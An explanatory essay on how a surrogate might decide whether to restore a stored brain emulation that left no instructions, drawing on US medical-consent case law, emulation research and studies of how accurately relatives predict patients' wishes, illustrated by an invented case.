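# Deciding for a stored digital mind that left no instructions about being restored

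## What is being decided when a stored mind left no instructions?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be a whole brain emulation, which is a software model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and remember as that person did. It could also be an AI system, though whether such systems have minds is disputed. Either could be stored as a backup, an inactive record from which someone could run the mind. Restoration means running it again from that record.

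Nobody can ask a backup whether it wants to run. The person might have left a directive, meaning instructions for when she cannot decide. If she didn't, someone else has to decide for her, and no rules have been written for stored minds. The obvious place to start is to borrow the rules that medicine and law have for patients who cannot speak for themselves.

Those rules use four terms. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so a patient may have the capacity to choose lunch but not to choose surgery. A surrogate is anyone who decides for a person who lacks capacity. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate must choose what the person would have chosen, even if the surrogate thinks the choice unwise. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate must choose what is best for the person. In the United States, surrogates use this standard mainly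 when nobody can work out what the person would have wanted.

All of this assumes a living patient, but with a stored mind, part of the question is whether there is anyone to decide for.

### How far the technology has got

Nobody has yet stored a human mind in a form that could run. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains what such a record would need by distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs. An emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary may imitate her style and opinions well. But if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. A dead woman's letters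 are therefore evidence about her, but she could not be restored from them.

By this measure, there is still a very long way to go. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, roughly 0.00007% of the whole. Researchers have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, Zanichelli and colleagues report. A map alone would not be enough. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, an undated collection of researchers' views, the doctoral student Davy Deng points out that scientists have the complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm, and still cannot emulate its brain activity.

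Claims of more advanced emulation need careful reading. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the company's figures as over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, connected to a virtual body. Two weeks later, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a preprint called *The digital sphinx* showed a network based on a worm's wiring driving a virtual fly's body. A peer reviewer of the preprint called the company's phrase "brain uploading" deceptive, and Carboncopies, an emulation-research foundation, asked for agreed definitions and tests of success. If a network with a worm's wiring can learn to walk like a fly, a program that talks like a dead woman may reproduce very little of her brain, and her family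 can't tell from the voice alone how much it reproduces.

Any date for the first running human brain emulation is a guess. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written after a year's work on a 175-page study of the subject, calls one plausible within the next few decades, though not the next few years. In the meantime, people who hope to be revived have their brains preserved by deep cooling or chemical fixation and leave the method of revival to be worked out later. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) describes three ways to revive the people stored at Alcor, a cryonics organisation: repair the tissue in place, scan it and physically rebuild the person, or scan it and run an emulation, the only one of the three that would produce a digital mind.

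Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 US physicians about whether a preserved brain could still hold what restoration needs (*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, PLOS One, May 2026). The physicians imagined a patient whom a team preserves within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose scans and biopsies show a brain intact down to the synapse. They gave a median probability of 25.5% that much of the information behind long-term memory and personality is still there, such that revival may be technically possible even in the distant future. On the looser question of whether preservation could plausibly allow some form of revival, 27.9% answered somewhat or very plausible and 47.0% somewhat or very implausible.

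The survey is decent evidence that American doctors do not regard the idea of revival as absurd, but weak evidence about whether it will work. The 25.5% figure is for a preservation that went almost perfectly, and it does not account for whether anyone will ever build the means of revival, pay for it, or still have the brain. Few physicians study how brains store memories, and neuroscientists in an earlier survey by the same team gave a median answer of 40% to a similar question. Two of the survey's three authors work for organisations that preserve people.

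For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in the field, and 22 of the 46 they invited responded. On average, respondents gave whole brain emulation a 62% chance of ever being technically able to revive people preserved in 2025 or earlier, compared with 53% for rebuilding by molecular machines and 23% for cell repair. The researchers also asked whether an optimal emulation would be revival, with experience genuinely continuing, for the respondent or for someone they knew who had signed up. Sixteen of the 22 (73%) at least leaned towards yes, five (23%) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure.

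That is a small group, recruited through a conference and personal networks, and McKenzie and colleagues expect it to be more optimistic than other scientists. Philosophers split differently on a related puzzle, the teletransporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In a poll that McKenzie and colleagues cite, 40.1% called this death and 35.2% called it survival. A larger sample would not settle the matter, because the disagreement is over what counts as the same person. Given these surveys, a surrogate cannot assume an answer, or assume that the person who left the backup shared the surrogate's view.

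A developer that keeps a retired AI system's weights, the numbers fixed by training, has an exact record of the system and can routinely run it again on suitable hardware. Anthropic, for example, has committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models. But nobody knows whether such a model has a mind, or whether there was ever anyone to consult. With a stored human, there was certainly a person, and the doubt is whether she can be restored.

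### The case of Ines

In an invented case, Ines had her brain scanned at 58 and died at 60 without ever saying whether she wanted to be restored. Thirty years later, restoration has become possible. Her daughter wants her back, but her husband, who has remarried, objects. If she were restored, her son would lose his inheritance, and the company that stores her backup, its custodian, could earn money from her skills. Twenty years of her messages survive, the last of them written after the scan.

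The case assumes advances in brain scanning as well as computing. Mapping a brain at synaptic resolution today requires fixing and slicing it after death, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe, and Merkle knew of no detailed published proposal for a molecular scan that would leave a whole human brain intact. Ines survived her scan and lived for two more years. A restored Ines would wake at 58 with no memory of those years or of anything she came to believe or want in them. If she changed her mind about something important at 59, the change would be missing from the backup, though the messages may show it.

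The husband's position resembles that of Alan Sinclair, a British cryonics pioneer and the subject of the short documentary *Love Immortal*. According to a summary of the film in the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, Sinclair expected to see his cryopreserved wife Sylvia again, then unexpectedly fell in love with another woman. Remarriage after a death ordinarily wrongs nobody. Whether that is still true when the first wife might return depends on what she is in the meantime.

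### Patient, dead person or record

On one reading, Ines is a patient. She exists but lacks capacity, and a treatment is available that would restore it. Her surrogate then has the same task as a surrogate in a hospital, which is to choose as she would have chosen or, failing that, to do what is best for her. Leaving her in storage amounts to withholding treatment, and deleting the backup amounts to killing her or something close to it. Alcor uses this language too. Merkle calls the people in its care patients throughout and lists restoring them to health as one of the three elements of its mission. This is weak evidence that the reading is right, since an organisation that charges for storage has its own reasons to call them patients.

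It is hard to see the file as an unconscious patient during the two years after the scan. At 59 Ines was awake and had full capacity, and nobody would have said that she was also lying unconscious in a data centre. If the file wasn't a patient then, something must have made it one when she died, although nothing in the file changed. A defender can reply that it became a patient when it became the only remaining way for her life to continue. That is coherent, but it makes Ines's condition depend on events outside the file, which is not true of any hospital patient.

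Alternatively, Ines died at 60 and left a backup among her belongings. Her surrogate then resembles an executor, and what matters is what she wanted while alive and what the living owe to her memory. The best-interests standard is hard to apply because the dead have no present welfare to improve, though some philosophers hold that a person's interests can outlast her. Her silence also has different consequences. Doctors treat an unconscious patient who has said nothing because they assume she would want to live, but someone who wants to use a dead woman's remains in a new way normally has to show that she agreed.

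Current practice with preserved bodies follows this reading, in that preservation begins only after a declaration of death. But definitions of death usually include the word "irreversible". If restoration works and brings back Ines herself, then her death was reversible. The reading is therefore consistent only for someone who thinks that restoration would fail, or that whoever woke up would be somebody else.

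The remaining possibility is that the backup is only a record, and is nobody until it runs. Her surrogate is then deciding whether to bring a person into existence, and the closest comparison is choosing to have a child or implant a stored embryo. Substituted judgment no longer has its usual subject, because the person who would live the life has never wanted anything. The best-interests question becomes whether the life would be good for whoever lives it. On a common view of the ethics of creating people, declining to start that life leaves no one worse off. This reading fits retired AI systems most easily. Its weakness is that, unlike a child born from an embryo, the new person would wake up remembering a wedding, recognising her daughter and regarding the house as hers.

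Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, explains why argument alone may not decide between these readings. An emulation that behaves exactly as the original did might still lack consciousness, if consciousness depends on what a thing is made of as well as how it is organised. Even if it is conscious, it may not be the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit holds, influentially, that personal identity has no firmer basis than psychological continuity, the links of memory and character between one time and another. Kent grants that there may be no good reason to reject this view today, but compares it with views of fatherhood before genetics. People could reasonably think that being a child's father meant only filling the role, until the discovery of DNA supplied a further fact that many came to care about. A future science of consciousness might similarly show that someone who remembers being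 Ines is not necessarily Ines.

A surrogate who cannot wait for that science can still be sure that what Ines wanted matters, because it counts on every reading. Depending on the reading, it counts as a patient's right to govern her own treatment, as a dead person's will, or as a living woman's say over what others might later make from a scan of her brain. The surrogate cannot rely on her welfare in the same way, because the readings differ on whose welfare it would be.

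### How the choice differs from one in a hospital

Surrogates in hospitals can seldom wait without harming the patient, because the disease progresses while they deliberate. A stored mind does not deteriorate if the custodian looks after the file. Ines is the same after sixty years in storage as after thirty, and she feels nothing in between. Any deadline comes from outside, such as when a custodian goes bankrupt or the money for storage runs out. Refusing to restore her this year therefore usually just postpones the decision, while deleting her is irreversible.

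Ines does lose the people who knew her if the decision is delayed. Hospital rules rely on relatives because they have seen the patient recently and can report how she talked about illness and death. After thirty years, Ines's daughter remembers her as she was half a lifetime ago. After a hundred, her closest living relatives may know her only from photographs and have no better idea of what she would choose than the custodian's staff do.

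Restoring Ines also involves more than agreeing to a ventilator, which continues a life already under way in a world the patient knows. Restoring her would begin a life on somebody's hardware, so the surrogate has to ask who controls the machine, who pays for it and whether anyone can switch it off. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a mind could run on a system whose controller does not have its interests at heart, and observe that this may be more worrying for people who believe that the emulation really is them. Kent notes that once one scan exists, running it many times would probably be easier than scanning many people. Someone therefore has to decide how many copies of Ines to run, as well as whether to restore her.

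Early restorations would also be experiments. Merkle argued that a revival method needs to be tested on human subjects before anyone uses it on stored patients, and that ethical limits on such tests would force developers to rely heavily on simulations and emulations. If emulations are minds, the first ones would be research subjects, and a surrogate who agrees to an early restoration may be enrolling Ines in a trial.

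Finally, Ines could speak for herself once restored. Families who refuse a treatment and lose the patient never learn whether they were right, but hers might find out within minutes. However, they could ask for her consent only after restoring her. If she said she never wanted this, they could not simply undo their decision, because stopping her would mean ending the life of a conscious woman at her own request, which is graver than leaving a file alone.

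Whether Ines would be glad to wake also depends partly on what she believed at 58. One respondent to McKenzie and colleagues' survey wrote, "Identity is as identity does." On this view, a faithful emulation of someone who welcomed emulation would still welcome it, but if the person had philosophical objections, her emulation would be distressed to find herself running on a machine, unless she had accepted the possibility beforehand. Ines's messages from before the scan are the most likely place to find out what she believed.

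## What would the person have chosen?

Before anyone searches Ines's messages for what she would have chosen, they need to settle what "would have chosen" means. Courts have used substituted judgment for two centuries, at first in decisions about money. *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (Liacos, 1977), one of the opinions that brought the standard into American medicine, traced it to an English ruling of 1816. The English court approved a gift from an incapacitated man's estate to someone he had no duty to support, acting as nearly as it could on the motives that would have moved him.

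### Quinlan, Saikewicz and Conroy

Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing one night in April 1975, for reasons that nobody established. Brain damage left her in a persistent vegetative state, awake at times but aware of nothing, and she needed a respirator to breathe. Her father asked the New Jersey courts for authority to remove the respirator. Her doctors, the hospital and the state opposed him.

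Hughes (1976), in *In Re Quinlan*, imagined Karen Quinlan "miraculously lucid for an interval", understanding her condition and knowing that she would soon return to it. He reasoned that she could then have chosen to stop the respirator, and that she should not lose that right merely because she could not exercise it. According to testimony, she had told friends that she would not want to be kept alive on machines as other dying people had been. Hughes found these remarks too "remote and impersonal" to show what she would choose. The court nevertheless let her father and family give their "best judgment" of her decision, and allowed them to act on it if her doctors and a hospital ethics committee agreed that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to conscious life.

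The court said it could not tell what Quinlan wanted, but it still let her family act on their view of what she wanted. It allowed this because it thought the overwhelming majority of people would make the same choice in her condition. A surrogate for Ines cannot rely on such a majority. Hughes also contrasted Quinlan with Delores Heston, an injured young woman whom surgery and a blood transfusion could return to a long and healthy life. If restoration works, Ines's situation is much closer to Heston's, so *Quinlan* gives little support to a surrogate who wants to refuse it.

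Joseph Saikewicz had never been able to form a view about medical treatment. He was 67, had lived in state institutions for over fifty years, had a mental age of under three, and could not speak. He had leukaemia. Chemotherapy gave him a 30 to 40 percent chance of remission, probably lasting between two and thirteen months, with severe side effects. Without it he would probably die painlessly within weeks or months. Most people with the disease chose chemotherapy.

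Liacos held that what most patients choose did not settle what Saikewicz would have chosen. The court had to decide what he would choose if he were competent, taking into account his present and future incompetence. Other patients know why the drugs hurt, and hope makes the pain tolerable. Saikewicz would have been in pain in a strange place, perhaps restrained, without ever understanding why. The court concluded that he would have refused treatment.

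The result is humane, but it is hard to see it as his choice, because no remark or habit of his suggested he would want it. The court worked out what a reasonable person in his position would want, then attributed that answer to him.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Conroy, Matter of* (1985) concerned Claire Conroy, an 84-year-old woman who had once been competent and was still partly conscious. She had severe dementia and received food through a tube in her nose. She could not speak, but she sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair. Her nephew and guardian wanted to remove the tube. She died while the case was before the courts, but the judges ruled anyway, by six to one according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). They set out three tests, any one of which would let a surrogate end treatment for a patient in her condition.

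| Test | Evidence of the patient's wishes | What else must be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | Clear proof that she would have refused the treatment | Nothing |
| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused | Her pain and suffering with treatment markedly outweigh whatever pleasure or satisfaction she still gets from life |
| Pure-objective | None, though an earlier wish to stay alive despite any pain rules the test out | The burdens clearly and markedly outweigh the benefits, and her pain is so severe that treating her would be inhumane |

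Only the subjective test is substituted judgment in the full sense. The limited-objective test combines substituted judgment with a narrow version of best interests, and the pure-objective test is best interests alone. The New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that a surrogate must know what a patient chose in order to carry out that choice, and that when nobody knows, it is "naive to pretend" that the surrogate is exercising the patient's right to decide.

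Two years later, in *Matter of Peter by Johanning* (Garibaldi, 1987), the same court held that the balancing tests cannot apply to a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who experiences neither the benefits nor the burdens that a surrogate is supposed to weigh. A backup experiences nothing either, so someone who proposes to delete Ines cannot argue that storage is making her suffer. They would have to argue from what she wanted or from a forecast of her life after restoration, and the judges in these cases never had to make such a forecast.

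### Why her choice should count

The argument for substituted judgment is that a person has authority over her own life and should not lose it when she can no longer speak for herself. Liacos argued that a competent patient may refuse a treatment that most people accept, so the state gives patients who lack capacity a lower status than everyone else if it always treats them.

The standard also protects people with unusual views. Ines may have thought that life on a computer was undignified, or she may have wanted to see the next century under almost any conditions. Her surrogate has to respect either view. Her daughter, husband and son all want something from the decision, and requiring them to argue from her messages at least keeps the discussion about her.

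But this case for the standard is only as strong as the evidence of what the person wanted. The surrogate is carrying out Ines's decision if she considered restoration carefully and told a friend her conclusion, but not if she never thought about the question. Her daughter might still guess correctly what Ines would have said, and it is reasonable to prefer a good guess to a bad one, but a correct guess would not mean that Ines had decided.

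A defender can instead make a weaker claim, that the surrogate should choose something that fits the kind of person Ines was. This seems right and requires less evidence, but it also gives less guidance. Ines was curious about the future and devoted to a marriage that has since ended, so restoration and permanent storage could both fit her character.

### Which Ines gets to decide?

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) point out in *"What the Patient Would Have Decided"* that the standard requires a surrogate to imagine that the patient is competent, but does not specify how competent, or what else to imagine about the circumstances in which she decides. Until somebody specifies these details, "what she would have decided" has no single answer, and more evidence about her, such as her letters, won't provide one.

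In the court cases, the answer already depended on what the judge chose to hold constant. Hughes imagined Quinlan awake but kept her prognosis the same. Liacos imagined Saikewicz competent but kept the fact that he would not understand his treatment while he was going through it. If Liacos had instead imagined a man with the same leukaemia and the same odds of remission who understood his chemotherapy throughout, that man might well have accepted it, as most patients did.

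For Ines, the answer depends on more details of the circumstances described to her. Suppose her messages show that at 58 she was happily married, curious about the future and wary of large companies. If someone had asked her on the day of the scan whether she would want to run again after her death, she might have said yes, picturing a return to her husband within a few years. She might have hesitated if told that it would take thirty years, that her profession would be gone and that a company would own the hardware. If she had also been told that her husband would be married to somebody else, she might have refused, or she might have said that her daughter was reason enough to return.

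How long Ines has to think also matters. If she hears about the remarriage and has to answer within the hour, she may say no. After a year, she may have grieved, become curious about the new world and changed her answer. A surrogate who considers only her first reaction will mistake shock for a settled preference.

Suppose that in the two years she lived after the scan, Ines nursed a dying friend and wrote, at 59, that one life was enough for anybody. That view should count for more than her earlier one. Someone who thinks of the backup as a patient could object that the stored mind never went through this, and that its own last opinion was the one it held at 58. But the woman of 59 was the only Ines awake, she knew everything the woman of 58 knew and more, and she was free to delete the backup or keep it.

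One reply to Broström and colleagues is to keep the person's values as they were when she last had capacity but correct her factual beliefs. Consent works roughly this way for a living patient, whose doctor tells her the truth about her options without trying to change her character. On this rule, the surrogate should ask what Ines would have chosen if she had known about the remarriage.

The rule probably handles most hospital cases, but it works less well after thirty years, because some of what a person wants depends on what she believes. Ines's wish to come back to her husband came partly from her attachment to him and partly from her assumption that he would be waiting. Without that assumption, nobody can say how much of the wish would remain. If she understood the world of thirty years later, some of her values might also change along with her beliefs.

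Correcting the facts also weakens the evidence, because Ines wrote only about the world she knew. Each correction makes the imagined choice more relevant to the real one but takes it further from anything she wrote about. The corrections may be wrong too, as happened with Claire Conroy. In 1982 two surgeons recommended amputating her gangrenous leg to save her life. Her nephew refused because he was confident that she would not have wanted the operation, and the gangrene did not kill her. So the choice he imagined for her, between amputation and death, was not the one she faced. Ines's surrogate would have to rely on much less certain predictions, including whether the person who wakes will be Ines at all.

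A better reply is that the missing details often make no difference. Hilda Peter, the patient in Garibaldi's case, had given her close friend Eberhard Johanning full authority over her medical care. After she collapsed and did not regain consciousness, he reported that she had directed him to refuse life-sustaining treatment in a situation like hers. The court also had nine other reliable accounts of her dislike of such treatment. It is hard to think of a reasonable way to fill in the details that would have her wanting the feeding tube.

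Ines's surrogate can run the same check by asking whether several versions of her would agree. If she wrote for years that an emulation would be an impostor in her house, her husband's remarriage doesn't affect the answer. If the remarriage does change the answer, and none of her messages show how much it would have mattered to her, substituted judgment cannot settle the question, and the surrogate should admit this and turn to another standard. Substituted judgment is therefore usable for people with strong, stable views, but they are also the people most likely to have written a directive.

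### Grading the evidence

Garibaldi said the best evidence of what a patient would choose is a living will, a written statement of her preferences about life-sustaining treatment. Ines left nothing like it. The next best evidence is an explicit remark about her own restoration. In *Conroy*, the New Jersey judges asked how recent, consistent and thoughtful a patient's remarks were, and admitted they had been wrong to disregard what Karen Quinlan told her friends. They also said that an offhand reaction to someone else's treatment might satisfy the limited-objective test, even though it was too vague for the subjective test.

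By those measures, the surrogate has good evidence if Ines told her sister three times to wake her when the technology worked, the last time a month before she died, and almost none if she said it once, at 40, on the way out of a film. A comment about a neighbour's plan to store a backup falls somewhere in between, and is closest to what Quinlan said to her friends.

Ines's views about identity don't settle whether she would have chosen to be restored. If she believed that an emulation would be only a copy, she had one less reason to say yes, because she couldn't have seen restoration as more life for herself. But she might still have liked the idea of leaving a copy for her daughter. And if she was sure that the emulation would be her, she might still have felt that sixty years was enough.

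Religious views have the same limits, and Ines's church membership alone is even weaker evidence. It shows what her church taught, but many believers ignore parts of what their churches teach. The surrogate should give her membership more weight if she followed that teaching in other decisions when doing so meant giving something up.

Payments for storage are useful evidence because they are actions, and some may date from after the scan. If Ines read the terms and renewed by hand at 59, she was still keeping the option open at a time the backup doesn't cover. An automatic payment she may have forgotten is much weaker evidence, and free storage through an employer is no evidence at all. If she stopped paying, she might have changed her mind or been short of money. Paying in advance for decades of storage is better evidence than any of these, since she must have expected the backup to outlast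 her.

Her choices in comparable matters are weaker evidence, mainly because so little is comparable to being restored. Liacos warned that anyone reasoning from other people's choices must check that the situations are alike, and the same applies to reasoning from a person's own past. Suppose Ines accepted every treatment her doctors offered in her last illness. She was trying to keep her life with her husband and her work, and restoration would give back neither. Emigrating alone at 45 might be a closer comparison, because it shows how she felt about starting again among strangers.

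Sometimes a family can offer only its own opinion. In *Matter of Spring*, a Massachusetts case, a patient on dialysis had never expressed any wish about it while he was competent, but his wife and son believed he would ask to stop. He had kicked nurses and pulled the needles out of his arm. Those acts might have been a refusal, or just confusion and discomfort, but they gave his family and the judges some behaviour to interpret, which Ines's daughter does not have.

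What most people would choose is the weakest evidence of what this person would have chosen. Liacos thought it reasonable to give it weight in Quinlan's case, because anyone with her injuries would be in much the same state. He gave it much less weight in Saikewicz's case, because Saikewicz's situation was so unlike that of other patients. There is no record of what people choose about restoration, because nobody has ever faced the choice. Surveys measure what people expect to want, and the people who answer them are often unusually interested in the subject.

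A family that wants a particular answer can easily find it somewhere in twenty years of messages. Massachusetts courts guard against this by holding a full hearing before they substitute their judgment for a patient's. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), the patient must be present and has a right to a lawyer, at public expense if she is poor. Ines cannot attend in any useful sense, but a lawyer could still search the same messages for passages her daughter left out.

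### Does making a backup show a wish to return?

Ines had her brain scanned and let a company store the result. Her daughter's simplest argument, and perhaps her best, is that Ines probably would not have done this unless she wanted to come back.

She might have made the backup for reasons other than wanting to be restored. She might have volunteered for a research project, accepted a scan her employer offered to all staff, or wanted her family to have a record of her, much as people leave diaries. Perhaps she was undecided and wanted to keep the option open. How strongly the backup suggests that she wanted restoration depends on how often people who do not want it make backups anyway.

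A backup is stronger evidence that Ines wanted restoration if scanning was expensive and unpleasant than if it was free and routine. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before learning about the backup, the surrogate thinks it equally likely that she did or did not want restoration, and that 90% of people who want restoration make a backup. If scanning is free and routine, perhaps 60% of people who don't want restoration also make one. The backup is then only 1.5 times as likely if she wanted restoration, and the probability that she did rises from 50% to 60%. If scanning is expensive and unpleasant, so that only 5% of people who don't want restoration make a backup, it is 18 times as likely, and the probability rises to about 95%.

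If the consent form for the scan included a question about restoration and the person left it blank, she was probably undecided, or at least unwilling to commit herself. If nobody asked her, we can infer very little from her silence.

A person who clearly wanted a backup may not have wanted to be restored in all circumstances. Ines may have wanted protection against a fatal accident the following week, so that she could return to the life she had just left. That does not show that she wanted to start again after thirty years, and it is even weaker evidence that she would agree to an experimental restoration or to several copies of herself running at once. Similarly, a man who freezes sperm before cancer treatment has shown that he may want children if he recovers, but not whether he wants them if he dies. Fertility doctors and judges already have to answer that second question.

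### Fatherhood after death

Doctors can sometimes retrieve living sperm from a man shortly after his death. If he left no written consent, somebody has to infer whether he would have wanted a child he would never meet. This is probably the nearest precedent for Ines, because the surrogate has to infer a wish to begin a life, whereas the Quinlan, Saikewicz and Conroy cases were about whether to prolong one.

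In its 2018 opinion *Posthumous Retrieval and Use of Gametes or Embryos*, the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers retrieval and use justifiable if the dead person authorised them in writing. Without written authorisation, it advises clinics to consider requests only from the surviving spouse or partner, and no clinic has to agree.

A New York court went further in *Matter of Zhu* (2019). Peter Zhu, a 21-year-old West Point cadet, was fatally injured while skiing. He was unmarried, and although he had agreed to donate his organs, he had left no instructions about his sperm. His parents asked the court to let doctors retrieve it. The judge allowed the retrieval immediately because time was short, and decided later how the sperm could be used. After hearing from the parents and others that Zhu had hoped to have children, the judge placed no restrictions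 on the parents' use of the sperm, which left them free to try to have a grandchild.

The weak step is inferring from Zhu's wish for children that he would have wanted them after his death. A young man who says he hopes for a family presumably imagines raising it. Zhu's remarks are little evidence of whether he would want a child who would never know him and whom his parents might bring up. Broström and colleagues identified this problem. Zhu made the remarks when he expected a long life, and he might have answered differently if he had known he was about to die.

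The two approaches lead to different results for Ines. Under the reasoning in *Zhu*, her daughter could cite any message in which Ines said she loved life or wanted to see her grandchildren grow up, although the grandchildren are now adults. Under the society's rule, the daughter's request would fail because Ines left no document. The only relative who could make a request is Ines's husband, and he objects.

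Neither approach fits Ines's case exactly. Zhu had stored nothing, whereas Ines chose to have the scan, so the inference about her at least starts from something she did. More importantly, if restoration brings Ines back, she will live the life that follows from the decision, which a dead father cannot do. Her love of life is then better evidence for restoring her than Zhu's hope for a family was for making him a father after death. This holds only if the person who wakes is Ines, and if Ines believed that it would be. If she thought the emulation would be somebody else, her love of her own life is no evidence either way about whether she wanted to start another person's.

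## How accurately do relatives predict the choice?

Ines's daughter may be certain that her mother would want to be restored, even if Ines left no instructions. Families often make similar claims in hospitals, and researchers have tested how often they are right. The researchers ask a person what treatment she would want in an imagined illness, then separately ask her surrogate to guess her answer. They can't test real decisions this way because an unconscious patient can't say whether the guess was correct.

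Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 English-language studies that had used this method, covering 151 imagined scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma for months with little chance of waking, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart her heart if it stops. Overall, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question.

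Surrogates whom the patient had chosen predicted no better than next of kin selected by law, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes with her predicted no better than those who had not. Later research on discussion is mixed. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) describes some studies in which talking mainly made surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know", and others in which planning ahead improved their predictions. Several studies found doctors less accurate than surrogates.

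In their own test, Meier and colleagues asked 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland to predict how their partners would answer a set of questions, then compared the predictions with the partners' own answers. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% predicted the exact answer. They did best on whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment after losing capacity with little hope of regaining it. They did much worse on whether their partner cared about choosing where to die, which 42% got wrong even when "important" and "very important" counted as the same answer.

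More than 80% of participants believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who claimed to know them very well were more accurate than those who said they knew little, but only by about two-thirds of a question out of eleven. The daughter's certainty is therefore some evidence that she is right, though probably much weaker evidence than she thinks.

### Projection

One reason for the errors is projection, or assuming that another person wants what you want. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, measured it in 90 pairs of relatives recruited at a Saudi hospital. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by importance, then ranked them again as the relative would. The researchers compared the rankings by correlation, where 1 means identical and 0 means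 unrelated. People's guesses correlated 0.68 with their own rankings and only 0.42 with the relative's actual rankings. After the researchers removed the part that the guesser's own views could explain, the 0.42 fell to 0.26.

Projection has some basis, since relatives tend to resemble each other and your own preference is some evidence of your sister's. But Ines's daughter, husband and son all want different things. If each of them assumes that Ines would want what they want, they will sincerely give three different accounts of her wishes.

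In the same study, spouses were the most confident, but siblings' predictions more often matched the person's own answers about which treatment outcomes would be acceptable (67%, against 55% for spouses and 35% for parents and children). The study had only 30 pairs of each kind, and the participants were mostly healthy, with an average age of 35, so the figures are too weak a basis for ranking relatives. They are still a reason to ask Ines's siblings as well as her husband and daughter.

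A surrogate may also predict one thing and choose another. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in Britain about a burdensome treatment for a patient who would die without it. If the treatment failed, the patient would survive bedbound or unaware. Participants gave the lowest chance of success at which they would accept the treatment for themselves, at which they would accept it for their partner, and at which they thought their partner would accept it. They predicted that their partner would choose much as they would. But when deciding for their partner, they accepted a chance of success about five percentage points lower than they predicted their partner would accept. Earlier conversations about the end of life did not close the gap. The study cannot show whether the predictions were right,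 because nobody asked the partners.

In interviews for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), a related study of older couples, surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some surrogates do not try to predict the patient's choice. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of 26 experienced surrogates said they had decided by the patient's best interests. So when the daughter says "she would want it", she may mean that Ines would choose it, that it would be good for Ines, or that she misses her mother. Whoever hears her should ask about each separately.

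### What is one relative's word worth?

Suppose a relative is right 68% of the time, whether or not the person would want restoration. Ines's daughter then has a 68% chance of saying yes if Ines would want restoration, and a 32% chance of saying yes if Ines would not. How much her yes should change the surrogate's estimate depends on the prior, the probability the surrogate gave to "Ines would want it" before hearing from anyone.

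If 25 out of 100 people like Ines would want restoration, their relatives would correctly say yes for 17 of those 25 and wrongly say yes for 24 of the other 75. Only 17 of the 41 yeses would be right, so a relative's yes raises the probability that Ines would want restoration from 25% to only about 41%. If the starting probability were 50%, the same yes would raise it to 68%.

| Prior | After one relative says yes | After two say yes, if their errors are independent | After one relative says no |
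| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 41% | 60% | 14% |
| 50% | 68% | 82% | 32% |
| 75% | 86% | 93% | 59% |

The column for two relatives overstates how much a second opinion adds in most families. It assumes that their errors are independent, so that one relative is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. Ines's daughter and son grew up with the same stories about her and have probably discussed the question with each other. If the son is only repeating his sister's yes, his answer adds nothing, and an even prior still rises only to 68%. If two relatives who both say yes have shared some conversations but also have memories of their own, it rises to somewhere between 68% and 82%. A friend from work who hasn't spoken to the family in years may add more than a second child. If the daughter says yes and the husband says no, and they are equally reliable, the surrogate is back at the prior.

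The assumption that relatives err equally in both directions is also doubtful. Someone who badly wants Ines back will say yes too easily. If, to use invented figures, her daughter would say yes in 85% of the cases where Ines wanted restoration and in 49% of the cases where she did not, the daughter would still be right 68% of the time across an even mix of cases. But if the surrogate starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Ines wanted restoration, a yes from the daughter raises that only to 63%, while a no lowers it to 23%. The surrogate should therefore take it seriously if the daughter says, against her own hopes, that her mother would have hated this.

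### Where could a prior come from?

In medicine, what most people want is a surprisingly good guide to what a particular patient wants. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a crude rule based on American opinion. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she doesn't want it otherwise. In a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no advantage over a rule that considered only her prognosis.

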